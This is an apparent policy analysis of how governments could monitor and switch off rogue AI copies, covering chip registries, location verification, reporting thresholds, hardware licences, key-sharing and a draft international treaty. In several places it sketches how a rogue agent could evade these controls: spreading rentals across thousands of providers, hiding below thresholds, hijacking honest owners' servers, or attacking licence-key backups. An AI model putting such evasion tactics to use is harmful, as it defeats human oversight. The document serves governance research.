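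Watching only the leading developers would miss most of the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI together used about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, less than a third of the world's stock. Cloud customers used some of the rest, and some ran systems that choose which advertisements and videos to show.

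Researchers also know much more about who owns the chips than about where they are. *AI Chip Owners* notes that Epoch AI's map of large AI data centres covers only a minority of the world's AI computing power. Governments may know more, but an official using public information to find a rogue copy would have only a list of companies that own chips and an incomplete map of data centres.

### Smuggled chips

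These figures exclude chips smuggled into China in breach of US export controls. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the researchers Grunewald and Fist that more than 100,000 advanced NVIDIA chips reached China this way in 2024, though the number is very uncertain. The Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026) reported that US prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with illegally sending China $2.5 billion worth of servers and AI technology. FDD Action (2026), a group that lobbies for tighter controls, cites a Reuters report that DeepSeek trained a model on smuggled Blackwell chips, which were NVIDIA's most advanced at the time.

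NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that smugglers are getting computers with NVIDIA chips into China.

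Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could bring China anywhere near the American companies' computing power, because that would take millions of chips. But far fewer smuggled chips could prevent a full shutdown. A hundred thousand, about 0.5% of the world's stock, could run 50,000 copies of a model that needs two chips per copy, and their owners have already shown that they will hide them from the US government.

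### What each monitoring tool would reveal

The main proposals differ in who has to report and in what the authorities would learn.

| Tool | Who reports what, and to whom | What the authorities would learn | What they still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Makers, sellers and resellers report each transfer of a chip to a national or international register | Who owns each chip | What the chip is running |
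| Cluster reports | Owners of very large data centres report their location and computing power to the government | Where the biggest sites are | Anything about smaller sites |
| Training reports | Developers or their cloud companies report very large training runs to the government | Who is building the most capable models | Where copies run afterwards |
| Identity checks | Cloud companies verify their customers and report the biggest users to the government | Who is renting chips | Whether someone else has taken over a customer's account |
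| Location verification | A chip answers a known server, and the exporter reports failures to the government | Roughly where the chip is | What the chip is running |

A registry needs a way to tell chips apart. Sastry and colleagues suggest giving each chip a physical identifier during manufacture, though they say engineers still have to work out how to do this cheaply without damaging the chip. Secret factories are a smaller worry, because advanced chips are so hard to make that an unregistered factory could hardly produce competitive ones. It would be easier to buy registered chips and lie about where they went, so a registry also needs inspections or location checks.

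Identity checks would have caught some of the behaviour that worried people in the forum debate about rogue AIs, where one participant had rented 24 H100s without showing identification. They would do less about the hacking agent in Colgan and colleagues' example, which worked through a real company's verified billing account, so the cloud provider's records would have been correct and looked harmless.

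A cloud company bills its customers by the hour, so it also knows how much computing power each one uses. Sastry and colleagues add that a cluster serving a model exchanges data with the internet constantly, while a cluster training one mostly reads data stored on site. The company can use these signs to tell training from inference without reading the customer's data, but it can't use them to tell a rogue agent from a customer-service chatbot. For that, it would have to check which model is running or what the model is doing. Researchers have proposed ways for chips to keep secure logs that prove limited facts about the computations they run, but these methods are immature.

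### How a signal's delay shows where a chip is

Location verification relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long that took. Then

distance to the chip ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

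Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 6 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 1,200 kilometres, so the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. Even if the signal travelled at the full speed of light, the chip would be at most 900 kilometres away. Mainland China is well over 1,500 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip isn't there.

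A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make the reply arrive early, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near. A slow reply may just mean that the network is busy. Using several landmarks can narrow down the area. The security of the chip's key matters as much as the timing, because a smuggler who managed to extract the key could leave a decoy in Singapore to answer for the chip.

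Dorsey (2026) says in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated the method on H100s. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reportedly uses something similar to protect its own AI chips from theft (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*).

But location checks find chips that have moved, and a rogue AI doesn't need to move any. The servers that Air and colleagues' agents hacked in three countries would have passed a location check both before and after the hack.

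### What the law requires at the end of 2026

The US government briefly had the beginnings of a monitoring system. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ calculations and the location and computing power of very large clusters. It also directed the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies check the identity of foreign customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished its rules on identity checks. California's SB 53 applies to developers above the same 10²⁶ threshold, but it doesn't require them to list their chips.

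The Chip Security Act would bring back part of this for exported chips. In June 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, proposed adding it to the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). Within a year of the bill's passage, the Commerce Department would have to require a way to check whether each exported data-centre AI chip had gone somewhere illegal. The department could choose estimating chips' locations from signal delays, regular inspections, or statements from a trustworthy American company that it still controls the chips. It could also record where each exported chip is and who uses it, creating a partial chip registry.

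The newer text is weaker than an earlier version (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), which required location verification itself. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out another weakness: the inspections must be "periodic" but need not be random, so an owner who knew the date could move the evidence beforehand.

The bill is close to becoming law. Faisal reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to include it in the defence bill, and that he was the last leader whose agreement was needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. A companion measure, the AI Overwatch Act, deals with Chinese companies that use the internet to rent advanced chips located in other countries. Tracking the chips wouldn't reveal who is renting them.

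The Chip Security Act is meant to keep chips out of China, and its exemptions limit its use for shutting down an AI. It doesn't cover chips in the United States, where much of the world's AI runs, or chips that their makers don't design or market for AI data centres. It also includes a clause clarifying that it doesn't direct the department to require a kill switch. The act's record might help an official find a rogue copy in Malaysia, but it wouldn't help find one in Ohio.

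The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks if a model takes more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. Separate EU energy rules require the owners of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their electricity and water use each year, but not what chips they have or who rents them. China requires companies to register generative AI services that are open to the public. From this the government can learn who offers a model, but not where every copy of it runs. Neither the EU nor China is known to keep a register of all the AI chips on its territory.

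### A site below the threshold

The main weakness of these rules against running copies is that most apply only above a certain size. Suppose a country requires every site with more than 1,000 AI chips to register. A site with exactly 1,000 chips is exempt, yet it could run 500 copies of a model if each copy needs two chips. The table shows how many copies could run on the largest exempt site under stricter and looser rules.

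| Sites must register above | Copies of a one-chip model | Copies of a two-chip model | Copies of a 24-chip model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | 10,000 | 5,000 | 416 |
| 1,000 chips | 1,000 | 500 | 41 |
| 100 chips | 100 | 50 | 4 |
| 10 chips | 10 | 5 | 0 |

The same exempt site would be nearly useless for training a frontier model. In practice, an H100 does about 400 trillion useful calculations a second. At that rate, 1,000 chips would take almost eight years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ calculations. Finishing in 100 days would take about 29,000 chips, and a registry with any of the thresholds in the table would include a site that big.

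The thresholds in actual rules have been much higher or have served other purposes. Executive Order 14110 called for reports on clusters capable of 10²⁰ calculations a second, which is about 50,000 H100s doing 8-bit calculations. A cluster just below that threshold could have held about 25,000 copies of a model that needs two chips, without being reported. The EU's threshold of 500 kilowatts is far lower, at about 400 H100s, but the reports it requires are about energy.

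Sastry and colleagues wrote that individual copies of a model each need so little compute that it is "extremely difficult to detect which computers they're being run on". They concluded that governments should also regulate training, before there is anything to copy. Regulating training is sensible for models that don't exist yet, but it does nothing about weights that people have already downloaded, or about models just under the regulators' threshold.

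Governments could lower the threshold until it covered every server, but monitoring small-scale computing would intrude on a great many ordinary people and businesses. For that reason, one of the safeguards that Sastry and colleagues recommend is to exclude it. A government probably can't find every two-chip copy while also protecting those people's privacy.

High thresholds would still help against a large population in one place. If a rogue agent rented 20,000 chips from one cloud company, the bill and the electricity use would stand out. An agent that rented ten chips from each of 2,000 companies would be harder to notice, and a cautious agent would presumably do this if it could find that many companies willing to rent to it.

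### Training and running models on scattered machines

Site thresholds are based on the assumption that a big job needs a big site, which is becoming less true for training. Chips that train a model together normally exchange corrections after every step. For a model with 10 billion parameters at 16 bits each, sending these corrections (about 20 GB) takes 160 seconds over a one-gigabit internet connection. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, a method that lets each group of chips work alone for hundreds of steps between exchanges. With one exchange every 500 steps, the delay falls to an average of about a third of a second per step.

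The company Prime Intellect used a version of this method in 2024 to train a 10-billion-parameter model, INTELLECT-1, on a trillion tokens with computers on three continents. In March 2026 the Covenant-72B project reported training a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using machines that participants connected over the ordinary internet. A common rule estimates the calculations in a training run:

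calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

That gives 6 × 10²² for INTELLECT-1 and about 4.8 × 10²³ for Covenant-72B, an eightfold increase in about 16 months. The second run was still about 20 times below the EU's reporting threshold and 200 times below 10²⁶. So scattered training isn't yet a way to build a frontier model in secret, and a public project with many volunteers would be hard to hide anyway. But these runs do show that regulators should count all the chips used in one training run, wherever they are, not just those in each building.

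Inference is much easier to scatter. Separate copies don't have to exchange anything, so 500 copies can run just as well in 500 towns as in one building. Even a model too big for any one site can run across several, because each site needs to pass on only a small set of intermediate results for each token. The main drawback is delay. If four sites are each 20 milliseconds apart, a trip round all of them takes 80 milliseconds, so a single conversation is limited to about 12 tokens a second, which is slow but usable. In 2022, the Petals project ran a 176-billion-parameter model on consumer graphics cards over the internet at about one token a second.

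Guan and colleagues' worm also spread its inference across machines, and a registry of large sites wouldn't have included any of the 33 machines on their test network.

### Objections to monitoring, and replies

The most serious objection concerns civil liberties, because a government that knows who uses every powerful chip could use that information against its critics or business rivals. Spies would also want the list, and Sastry and colleagues warn that anyone who stole reports on training runs could learn how to build better models. They reply that governments already track many financial transactions and people's movements across borders, and that rules can exempt small users and limit what officials see. Their reply is convincing for a register of 50,000-chip clusters, but much less so for the close monitoring needed to find individual copies of an AI.

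Chipmakers object mainly to cost and risk. The Semiconductor Industry Association, their trade group, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who used to design chips, recalled that staff at NVIDIA, a member of the association, told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." NVIDIA didn't comment on his account, but its later actions support it. On 30 November it said it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits, Faisal reports.

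The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that tracking software could also give attackers a new way in. The CAIS Action Fund, which lobbies for the bill, replies that chips already send out temperature and power data, so adding a location check changes little. This is probably true for a commercial cloud. An owner who keeps chips off the internet for security would have a stronger complaint, but the bill would let the Commerce Department accept inspections instead of tracking software.

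Foreign customers may not trust chips that the US government can track or control. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over suspicions that its H20 chips could report their location or be shut down remotely. NVIDIA denied that they could. If tracking drives buyers to other suppliers, the US government will know less about the world's chips than before. Epoch AI reports that Huawei has already overtaken NVIDIA as the main source of AI computing power in China, but attributes this to a pause in NVIDIA's exports. The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department waive the Act's rules if foreign chips became too competitive.

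More efficient models may weaken monitoring more than any of this. As developers get the same ability out of fewer parameters, each copy needs fewer chips, and eventually it can run on chips that a registry wouldn't cover. Gaming cards already run models about as good as the best models of a year or so earlier. Sastry and colleagues accept that monitoring can't keep up with this trend. They suggest using the time monitoring provides to give defenders the strongest models and the most computing power before attackers can run something similar at home.

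The chips already in use are a more temporary problem. A registry that started with new chips would miss all the old ones at first, but if the world's stock kept tripling every year, the old chips would make up only a third of it after one year and a ninth after two. That coverage would be good enough for tracking frontier training, which needs huge numbers of the latest chips. But the old chips would still work, and the 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025 could run about 10 million copies of a model that needs two chips per copy.

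## Licences that chips or operators need to keep running

A chip registry can show officials where to look for a dangerous AI, but someone still has to reach each machine and switch it off. Under an operating licence, a machine may run only while the authorities keep renewing its permission, so they can stop it by declining to renew, even if they don't know where it is.

Operating licences come in two forms. A legal licence is a government's permission for a developer or data centre to run AI. If it lapses, the chips still work, but using them is against the law. A chip licence is a signed digital message that the chip needs to keep running. If no new message arrives, the chip stops, whatever its owner wants. A law-abiding company would stop in either case, but a smuggler would ignore the law, so only a chip licence could stop them.

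### How a chip licence works

The best-known proposal is *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Every high-performance data-centre AI chip would contain a security module. The module would stop the chip from working unless the chip's built-in software was up to date and, where the rules required a licence, the licence was current. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically, much as software companies renew the keys for paid programs.

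Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a more detailed design, which works like this:

1. When the chip powers on, its usage allowance is zero and it can't do useful work.
2. The chip generates a large random number, which the owner passes to the licensing authority.
3. If the authority approves, it uses a secret key to sign a licence for that number.
4. The chip checks the signature with a matching public key, which the manufacturer has built into its circuits. If the signature is genuine, the chip increases its allowance.
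5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. At zero, the chip stops until it receives another licence.

The random number is new each time, so a licence can't be reused. The chip holds only the public key, which can check signatures but can't create them.

Petrie calls this a dead man's switch, like the brake that stops a train if the driver lets go of a handle. If an owner keeps a chip offline in an unknown place, an "off" message might never reach it, but new licences wouldn't either, so it would stop when its current licence ran out. A legitimate owner with no internet connection could bring in new licences on a storage device. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) therefore proposes offline licensing as a worldwide "pause button" for AI.

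Petrie would put thousands of these locks on a chip, with each lock controlling a small but essential part of the chip's work. Ten thousand locks of 40,000 transistors each would add 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes an earlier design that puts the check in the chip's built-in software instead. Manufacturers could introduce this design sooner, but Petrie expects it to be less secure.

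### How long a licence should last

A licence can run out after a certain time or a certain amount of work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes keys that unlock a set number of operations. These keys suit limits on training, which uses chips heavily. They are less suitable for stopping a running copy, because a copy that uses a chip at a tenth of full speed could make a one-day allowance last ten days. A time limit avoids this problem but needs a clock that the owner can't change.

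Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip should need a keep-alive signal from the authorities every minute and stop if the signal didn't come. If licences lasted a week instead, an agent that needed an hour per attempt could try to copy itself 168 times before the last licence expired.

A network fault of a few minutes could stop every chip that depended on Nitzberg's signal. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that engineers have time to restore the connection or deliver licences another way. However, a rogue AI could also keep running for longer before its licences expired.

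*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a RAND proposal in which a chip with an expired licence would slow to 1% of its normal performance instead of stopping completely. A model that usually produces 50 tokens a second would then produce one every two seconds. An agent could still work at that speed, but defenders would have a hundred times longer to respond to each step.

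*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) also favours slowing chips down, because a complete stop would disrupt other work on the same system. Slowing them makes sense when the danger is uncertain or a hospital needs the service, but less so when a model could do serious harm with one short answer.

### Stopping one AI without stopping them all

A basic chip licence applies to the chip, not the model running on it. If an agent breaks into a well-run company's server and installs itself there unnoticed, the company will keep applying for licences, the authority will keep granting them, and the agent will keep running. A chip licence is much better at stopping smuggled chips and defiant owners than at stopping an intruder on an honest owner's machine.

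The authorities could deal with hidden intruders by letting every licence expire, then issuing new ones only to owners who had wiped their machines and reinstalled the software. Owners would do most of the searching, and they have access that governments lack. The Conficker clean-up took years partly because infected computers still worked, so their owners had little reason to act. Licences would give owners a reason, because a machine would stay off until its owner had cleaned it.

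Withholding licences would stop nearly every AI service on licensed chips, including those security teams were using to fight the outbreak. Owners might also make false declarations or reload an infected stored copy. Withholding licences would still be less destructive than shutting down the internet or the electricity grid, because ordinary computers would keep working.

A more precise method would tie permission to a particular model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) proposes that the most capable models run only in approved installations, with hardware that prevents unauthorised copying. The supporting evidence is thin so far. One system it cites moved a protected program between machines in 0.7 seconds, but the program had at most 16 kilobytes of data. The weights of the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model are about seven million times larger. Such a rule also wouldn't affect published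 weights on existing chips, which will run any model that fits.

### What exists today and what is missing

Many parts of such a licensing system are already in use. CNAS notes that iPhones use on-chip security to block unauthorised apps, and that Google uses it to check the chips in its data centres for tampering. NVIDIA adds secret keys to its H100 chips during manufacture, and each chip checks that its built-in software is genuine before starting. Intel has sold a product that unlocks extra processor features under licence.

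But companies generally didn't design these features to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make them secure enough. Ansari cites another four years for the new chips to become widespread, for a total of five and a half to eight years. In April 2026 Ansari judged that built-in off-switches were technically plausible but had no working prototypes.

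Governments could start with something weaker. CNAS suggests adding an early form of licence to exported chips through a software update. A later step would be *tamper-evident* chips, which show permanent signs of interference. These would be enough where inspectors visit, and Ansari thinks tamper evidence is the right standard for international agreements, as it is for nuclear inspections. They would do little at a site that inspectors don't know about, where chips would have to be *tamper-proof*, meaning that they resist interference.

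Even Petrie's much stronger design aims mainly to stop a secret project with about $1 billion from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. A design could meet that goal and still let a determined expert unlock a few, and one copy of a capable model may need only one or two. Chip licences are therefore more promising for limiting the number of rogue copies than for guaranteeing a full shutdown.

### Chips made before licensing began

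Licensing only new chips would leave the same gap as registering only new chips, because all the old ones would keep running. If the world's AI computing power grows *g*-fold each year and no old chips are scrapped, then after *t* years

unlicensed share = 1 ÷ *g*ᵗ

Epoch AI expected the world's stock of chips to roughly triple again in 2026. At that rate, unlicensed chips would make up just under 4% of the total after three years. At the average growth rate since 2022, which Epoch AI puts at about 3.3-fold a year, they would make up just under 3%.

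The number of unlicensed chips wouldn't fall, though. The table starts from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and assumes the stock triples every year.

| New chips need licences from | Unlicensed H100-equivalents | Share of the total three years later | Copies of a two-chip model they could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2027 | 60 million | 4% | 30 million |
| Start of 2028 | 180 million | 4% | 90 million |
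| Start of 2029 | 540 million | 4% | 270 million |

The share after three years is the same however long governments wait, but each year of delay triples the number of chips they can't switch off this way. The later rows may be too high, because Epoch AI warns that spending on AI may not keep growing so fast after 2026. Owners also scrap old chips, and if they scrapped a fifth each year, about half of the first row's 60 million would remain after three years.

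Gomes argues that the old chips limit this approach but don't defeat it, since governments also phased out leaded petrol and ozone-destroying chemicals gradually. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) instead ties the risk to the number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total.

Which of them is right depends on the danger. If the worry is that rogue AIs will outgrow legitimate ones, the share matters more, and 4% would be well within the 10% of AI work that EleutherAI's paper treats as tolerable. The number matters more if a single surviving copy can do the damage. The comparison with pollution also fails in that case, because rogue copies could multiply and leftover cans of chemicals can't. But once the copies had filled the unlicensed chips they could find, they would need a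 licensed chip to make another.

### Licensing companies and data centres

Governments could introduce legal licences much sooner, because they don't require new chips. Ansari considers registration and reporting of computing power practical today. Closer supervision also has precedents. Scher and colleagues point out that every commercial nuclear plant in the United States has two resident government inspectors, and that American slaughterhouses can't operate unless inspectors are on site.

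A licence would put the burden of proof on the operator. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security would have to establish that an incident had occurred before it could order a shutdown. A licensing law would instead require a company to show regularly that it met certain conditions, and the company would lose its permission to operate if it couldn't. The conditions could include a complete list of running versions and a successful shutdown drill. OpenAI would probably have failed to meet them in July 2026, when it lost track of one version of its research model.

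Barnett and colleagues describe *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan that would require licences above certain levels of computing power and make developers justify the safety of their systems. Gomes reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, asked the US government in 2025 to combine both forms of licence. Chips that power frontier models would need continuous permission to run, enforced by a tamper-resistant module.

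The United States already licenses some exports of AI chips, but its main power is to refuse the next delivery. Chipmakers can do the same. NVIDIA stopped supplying the Malaysian data-centre operator Megaspeed in June 2025 after Megaspeed resisted inspections, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026). Refusing deliveries puts pressure on a company that wants more chips, but doesn't switch off the chips it already has.

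Rules that apply only above a threshold of computing power used in training also leave gaps. Ansari lists several ways a capable model can stay below the threshold. For example, a developer can train it on a larger model's outputs, or make it more capable by letting it do more computation each time it runs. A licence to operate a data centre would close some of these gaps, because it would apply regardless of which model the centre ran. It still wouldn't bind people who ignore the law, or owners who don't know that an AI has taken over their machine.

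### Gathering chips into inspected sites

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. MIRI is a California nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of *superintelligence* (AI far more capable than humans). Like Sastry and colleagues, they focus mainly on chips, because software is much harder to monitor, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains.

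The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, slightly below what the strongest open models needed in 2025. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to find every group of connected chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025). These chips could operate only at declared sites open to inspectors. Large data centres could stay where they were and remain privately owned, but owners of smaller groups might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely.

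Such sites would make a shutdown much easier. Governments would know where most of the chips were, and inspectors could confirm that they were off. The coalition could also require a way to disable chips remotely. If its technical staff couldn't tell whether the chips at a site were doing something forbidden, the owner would have to power them down. The treaty would therefore work partly like a keep-alive signal, because chips could keep running only while the staff could tell that they were following the rules.

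Finding the smaller sites would be the hard part. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they aren't sure about those with 1,000, and they expect the search to get quite difficult below 100. Barnett and colleagues rate periodic inspections as technically ready, but think gathering chips into declared sites would still take significant work.

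An exempt group of 16 H100s could run eight copies of a model that needs two chips. The limit would be more effective against the largest open models, because 16 H100s have 1,280 GB of memory and the weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1,400 GB at 4 bits per parameter. But at 3 bits they would take up 1,050 GB, so with better compression even that model could fit on an exempt group.

The treaty aims mainly to stop people from building more dangerous models, and it would let them keep running today's. Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't stop people from using weights that are already public. They write that if a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would need more intrusive controls on inference as well. The treaty would work best if countries adopted it before anyone published such a model, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for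 it doesn't yet exist.

### Who holds the keys

Whoever can refuse a licence can stop the chip. A government with that power could use it against a foreign rival, a critic or a company that wouldn't cooperate. Ansari thinks many countries would reject a system that gave one government that power, and considers politics a bigger obstacle to remote disablement than engineering. A licensing system controlled by the United States would give chips a remote off switch, and China's internet regulator already suspected in 2025 that NVIDIA's chips had one.

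The usual reply is to share control, so that several governments have to sign each licence. If *n* governments hold keys and a licence needs *k* signatures, then

refusals needed to stop the chips = *n* − *k* + 1

The table shows what this means for five governments.

| Signatures each licence needs | Governments that must refuse to stop the chips | Keys a thief would need to keep them running |
|---|---|---|
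| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |

Requiring all five signatures would give the best protection against theft, but any one government could then shut down every chip in the system. If one signature were enough, a single government could keep a dangerous AI running after the other four had refused. Requiring three looks like the best compromise, though three governments would still have to agree to a shutdown in an emergency. Ansari notes that nobody has built a prototype of shared control or settled what should happen if a government doesn't respond.

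The MIRI treaty's council would make active decisions by consensus, so either the United States or China could presumably block an order to disable chips. Inspectors from either country could also block any training run above 10²² calculations.

Each country could instead hold the keys to the chips on its own territory. This would remove the fear of a foreign shutdown and might be much easier to negotiate. But a government that wanted to protect a dangerous AI could keep signing licences for the chips that run it.

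### A target for attackers

A central licensing authority would be a valuable target. Petrie points out that stealing its keys would let someone issue unlimited licences, and that destroying every copy of the keys would permanently disable the chips. Petrie recommends shared control, separate keys for different batches of chips, and backups in several places. These precautions are sensible, but each backup is another copy to guard, and a rogue AI that was good at hacking would have an obvious reason to target the backups.

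NVIDIA opposes any built-in switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes the company's slogan: "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." In August 2025 NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a kill switch in a chip would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit. CNAS replies that a licensing system doesn't need secret monitoring or hidden access to the chip. That answers the charge of spying, but Reber's argument still applies, because even a fully public licensing system lets an outsider stop the chip.

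NVIDIA also has a commercial reason to object, since customers might choose chips without a switch. But it is taking more control over who gets its products. Yildirim (2026) reports in *Nvidia Tightens Security Ahead of Jensen Huang's Hearings* that the company's new national security team will assess the risks customers pose.

The Chip Security Act wouldn't require chip licences either. But CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a version of the bill that would let officials study ways to reduce a chip's performance and perhaps require them within two years.

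Centralised control of AI could also help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues accept this, but argue that uncontrolled development is more dangerous because it could give a few people control of superintelligence. Their reply will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is realistic. Their suggested safeguards, which include narrow legal powers, openness and joint control by several countries, are worth having in any case.

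### Countries and chips outside the system

A licensing system works best if nobody can buy a good chip without a lock. CNAS is fairly optimistic about this, because a small number of allied countries control the supply chain for the most advanced chips. Ansari is more worried that production will spread to other countries at about the time licensing technology is ready. China already makes its own AI chips and could leave out any lock that the United States controlled.

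MIRI answers that an agreement can work without every country, provided its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Such an agreement could plausibly keep outsiders from building a frontier model, which takes tens of thousands of chips. The argument is much less convincing for stopping every copy of an existing model, because a country outside the agreement would need only a few chips to run one.

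Members could make joining more attractive. The MIRI treaty would let members buy AI chips and generally deny chips to non-members. Gomes suggests that regional bodies such as the African Union could check compliance, so that poorer countries wouldn't depend entirely on inspectors from richer ones.

Consumer graphics cards are harder to include in a licensing system. CNAS would apply licences mainly to data-centre chips, with at most limited controls on consumer cards. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. But exempting home computers would also exempt the gaming cards that already run fairly capable models.

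Better training methods would make the exemption for small groups of chips riskier every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls to about a third each year. To give the same protection, the treaty's limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. They would therefore also ban research into more efficient training, though they admit that such a ban is normally a bad idea.
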